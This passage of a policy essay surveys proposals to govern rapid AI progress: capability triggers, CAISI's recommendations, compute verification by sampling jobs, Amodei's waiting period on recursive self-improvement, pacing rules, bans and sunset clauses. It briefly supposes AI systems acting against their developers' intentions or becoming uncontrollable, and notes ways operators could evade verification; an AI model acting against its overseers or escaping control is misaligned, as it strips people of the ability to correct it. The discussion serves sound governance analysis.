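- An AI designs an effective biological weapon that someone could make with commercial equipment for less than a set sum.
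- AI systems acting against their developers' intentions cause more than a set amount of harm over a given period.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write the guidelines, with advice from companies and outside testers. If a threshold were crossed, officials would only consider moving resources, so they would still have to decide under pressure. This caution is reasonable while nobody knows where the thresholds should be, but it gives up much of the advantage of deciding in advance.

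Most of the 23 recommendations build the capacity that a trigger would need. They are meant to be "low-regret", or worth doing even if runaway AI research never happens. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and CAISI would place staff inside AI companies. Companies would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues would leave the disclosure of scientific findings voluntary. Other recommendations cover defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, electricity supply, chip exports, and talks with China.

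Six of the recommendations concern *verification*, ways for rivals to check one another's use of AI chips without seeing their secrets. A meter could record a data centre's power use, because training usually produces large, synchronised peaks that serving customers does not. An operator might disguise the pattern, though at some cost. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of computing jobs and compare the results. If a company uses a share *f* of its jobs for forbidden research and inspectors rerun *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one is

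1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of computing jobs are forbidden, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Small samples can therefore deter cheating, much as tax audits do. But inspectors can sample only the jobs they know about, so sampling would miss any run in a hidden data centre. Fist and colleagues cite an optimistic count of barely 50 people working on verification worldwide.

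In *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the proposals because they would give governments more options. Fist and Khan's essay sets out the seven goals behind the list, and one reader objected to the goal of extending America's lead in AI. Keeping a lead presumably means continuing the research that the policy might have to slow. Most of the measures under that goal would hold rivals back or protect American models from theft, which is compatible with a slower pace at home. Adding power and data centres fits less well, unless the government can control what companies use them for.

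### Amodei's speed limit

The most concrete trigger comes from Amodei, the head of a company that would have to obey it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation.

Under the first of the Anthropic CEO's five principles, companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. The second repeats his June proposal for independent tests and a power to block releases, but extends that power to internal training runs. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his condition that such decisions follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive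 judgement calls". The third would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth, Amodei considered limiting the computing that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety measures, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. A developer could then move faster by making its models safer, which a limit on computing would not allow. Parekh calls the combined powers something close to a licence to train.

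AI has helped to build AI for years, for example by writing code that filters training data, but Amodei wants to stop well short of models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Under the proposed speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

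How much time this gains depends on how much better each model is than the last. Suppose the newest model makes a company's research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model 1.5 times. In 60 days with the older model, the company does as much research as in 53 days with the newer one, so the wait sets it back a week. If the newer model sped up research tenfold and the older one fivefold, it would lose 30 days. The wait has the effect one wants from a speed limit, since it slows research only a little now and would slow it more if self-improvement took off.

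It may still be too weak. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with an AI that was only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The figures depend on uncertain assumptions, but it is easy to believe that researchers would keep making progress this way during a wait.

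The phrase "significantly greater" also needs a fixed baseline. Otherwise, a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and never have to wait. The FDA's patient monitor example avoids this problem by comparing every update with the original device. A speed limit could likewise compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the wait would add only 84 days even over six generations of models,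 and thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei answers that a single company that defects can put everyone at risk, so only a law that binds all of them is enough.

In August the AI Futures Project had proposed several stricter designs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would start with a temporary pause if dangerous abilities seemed close, and then move to one of these:

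| Rule | What someone has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research | when training ended and which model did the work | a big jump still arrives, only later |
| At least 70% of computing serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | how companies use their chips | better algorithms stretch the remaining 5% |
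| Each company stays below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | outside experts' estimates | nobody can measure such a risk well |

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best of these proposals in principle, because it directly rewards safer methods, but also the hardest to carry out. A ceiling of 1% a month would allow a single company to create a risk of about 11% over a year, which few people would accept from any other industry.

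Other critics distrust the company making the proposals or doubt that Congress can enact them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking why an industry should set its own pace, particularly when the company proposing it is winning the race. This is a good reason to keep Anthropic from choosing the thresholds, though it doesn't show that thresholds are a bad idea. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on AI's capabilities but, as Parekh points out, didn't say who would enforce them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but one political scientist told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass.

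### How much evidence is enough

Whoever writes a trigger has to decide in advance how much evidence justifies action. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on evidence and help produce more of it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms afterwards, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

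Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year that demands for evidence before regulation can serve to delay it. For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research while their products did harm. The evidence about AI is also skewed, because companies control much of it and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. There is no data on kinds of harm that have never happened. Casper and his colleagues listed 15 policies for gathering evidence, many of which resemble the ones in *Science*. The two groups agree on most of what governments should do first, but differ over what to do about a serious danger while the evidence is still missing.

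Geoffrey Irving, who has led research at Britain's AI Security Institute, raises the further problem that some answers may come too late to use. For the biological threshold, for example, the only conclusive test of whether an AI can design a working weapon is to make the weapon, so testers have to rely on indirect signs. People may also find out whether they can control an AI much more capable than themselves only after they have built one.

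A trigger can include a deadline in case no reliable test exists by a given date. The duty would then begin anyway, and developers could end it by showing that their models are safe. This would give them a reason to help create the test rather than hope it never arrives. But legislators should know when they vote that such a rule becomes a ban if the question behind the test can't be answered at all.

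*Radical Optionality* offers a less drastic way to prepare, through reporting duties, secure channels for sensitive information and whistleblower protection. It argues that if transformative AI may arrive soon, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. That goes too far, because governments often can't tell which measures improve the odds. But the measures it recommends demand little enough that they can be justified without such a sweeping argument.

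### Barring development now

Others think it is unsafe to wait for any trigger. In 2024, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and several colleagues published a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Among other things, it would forbid AI that improves AI. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard computing limits of 10^27 FLOP to train a system and 10^20 operations a second to run one.

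The case for a ban before any warning sign appears is strongest if AI can go from harmless to uncontrollable between two tests. A trigger would then go off too late, however carefully officials had set it. Unlike a ban already in place, a trigger also relies on governments to act when the warning comes. By then the companies may be richer and the public more dependent on their products, which could make acting harder.

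The most serious objection is that these rules would be hard to enforce. Better algorithms would weaken Aguirre's training limit, as they would any compute threshold, and a model that needs ten times the limit today would fit under it in about two years. A copied brain would need well under a hundredth of the computing speed he would allow. Other countries would have to join, and verification methods are too immature to show that they were complying. Until those methods improve, inspectors would need intrusive access to data centres, which could expose company and military secrets.

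A ban also needs a definition of what it forbids. "AI that improves AI" could include a program that filters training data, so somebody has to decide what level to forbid and how to measure it. A ban therefore faces most of the same design problems as a trigger, with the level set lower.

A ban could also mean losing some of AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Supporters of a ban would still allow specialised AI, including medical tools, so the loss depends on how many cures require a general system, which nobody knows.

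The two camps are closest on full recursive self-improvement. Amodei himself thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A law against it would have little downside today, since no AI can yet do it, and would not require a decision about every other use of AI. The camps still disagree about how far short of full recursive self-improvement the legal limit should be.

### Correcting a mistaken rule

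A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It suits a new technology because an outdated rule lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Sixteen surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004. Because the law ends if the legislature is deadlocked, a sunset clause favors the law's opponents, so it works badly for a protection that the public needs and a powerful industry dislikes.

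Legislators can reduce this problem by letting some duties expire sooner than others. A restriction on training might expire after three years, while the duty to report incidents and test results continues. Congress would then have recent evidence when it decided whether to renew the restriction, and the government would keep receiving reports even if Congress deadlocked.

*Delegated powers* allow faster corrections. The legislature sets the aim and the limits, and an agency sets the numbers, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's compute threshold. Amodei's waiting period works this way, although he mentions only the power to lengthen it. An agency should also be able to shorten a wait that achieves nothing. Congress could let the agency choose any wait from 30 to 180 days, require it to publish reasons for each change, and provide a right of appeal. Congress would have to state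 these limits clearly, because American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling.

An agency also needs a firm legal basis, or its rules may not outlast the officials who wrote them. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, to collect information from AI developers. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, but Fist and colleagues note that it never completed the rule.
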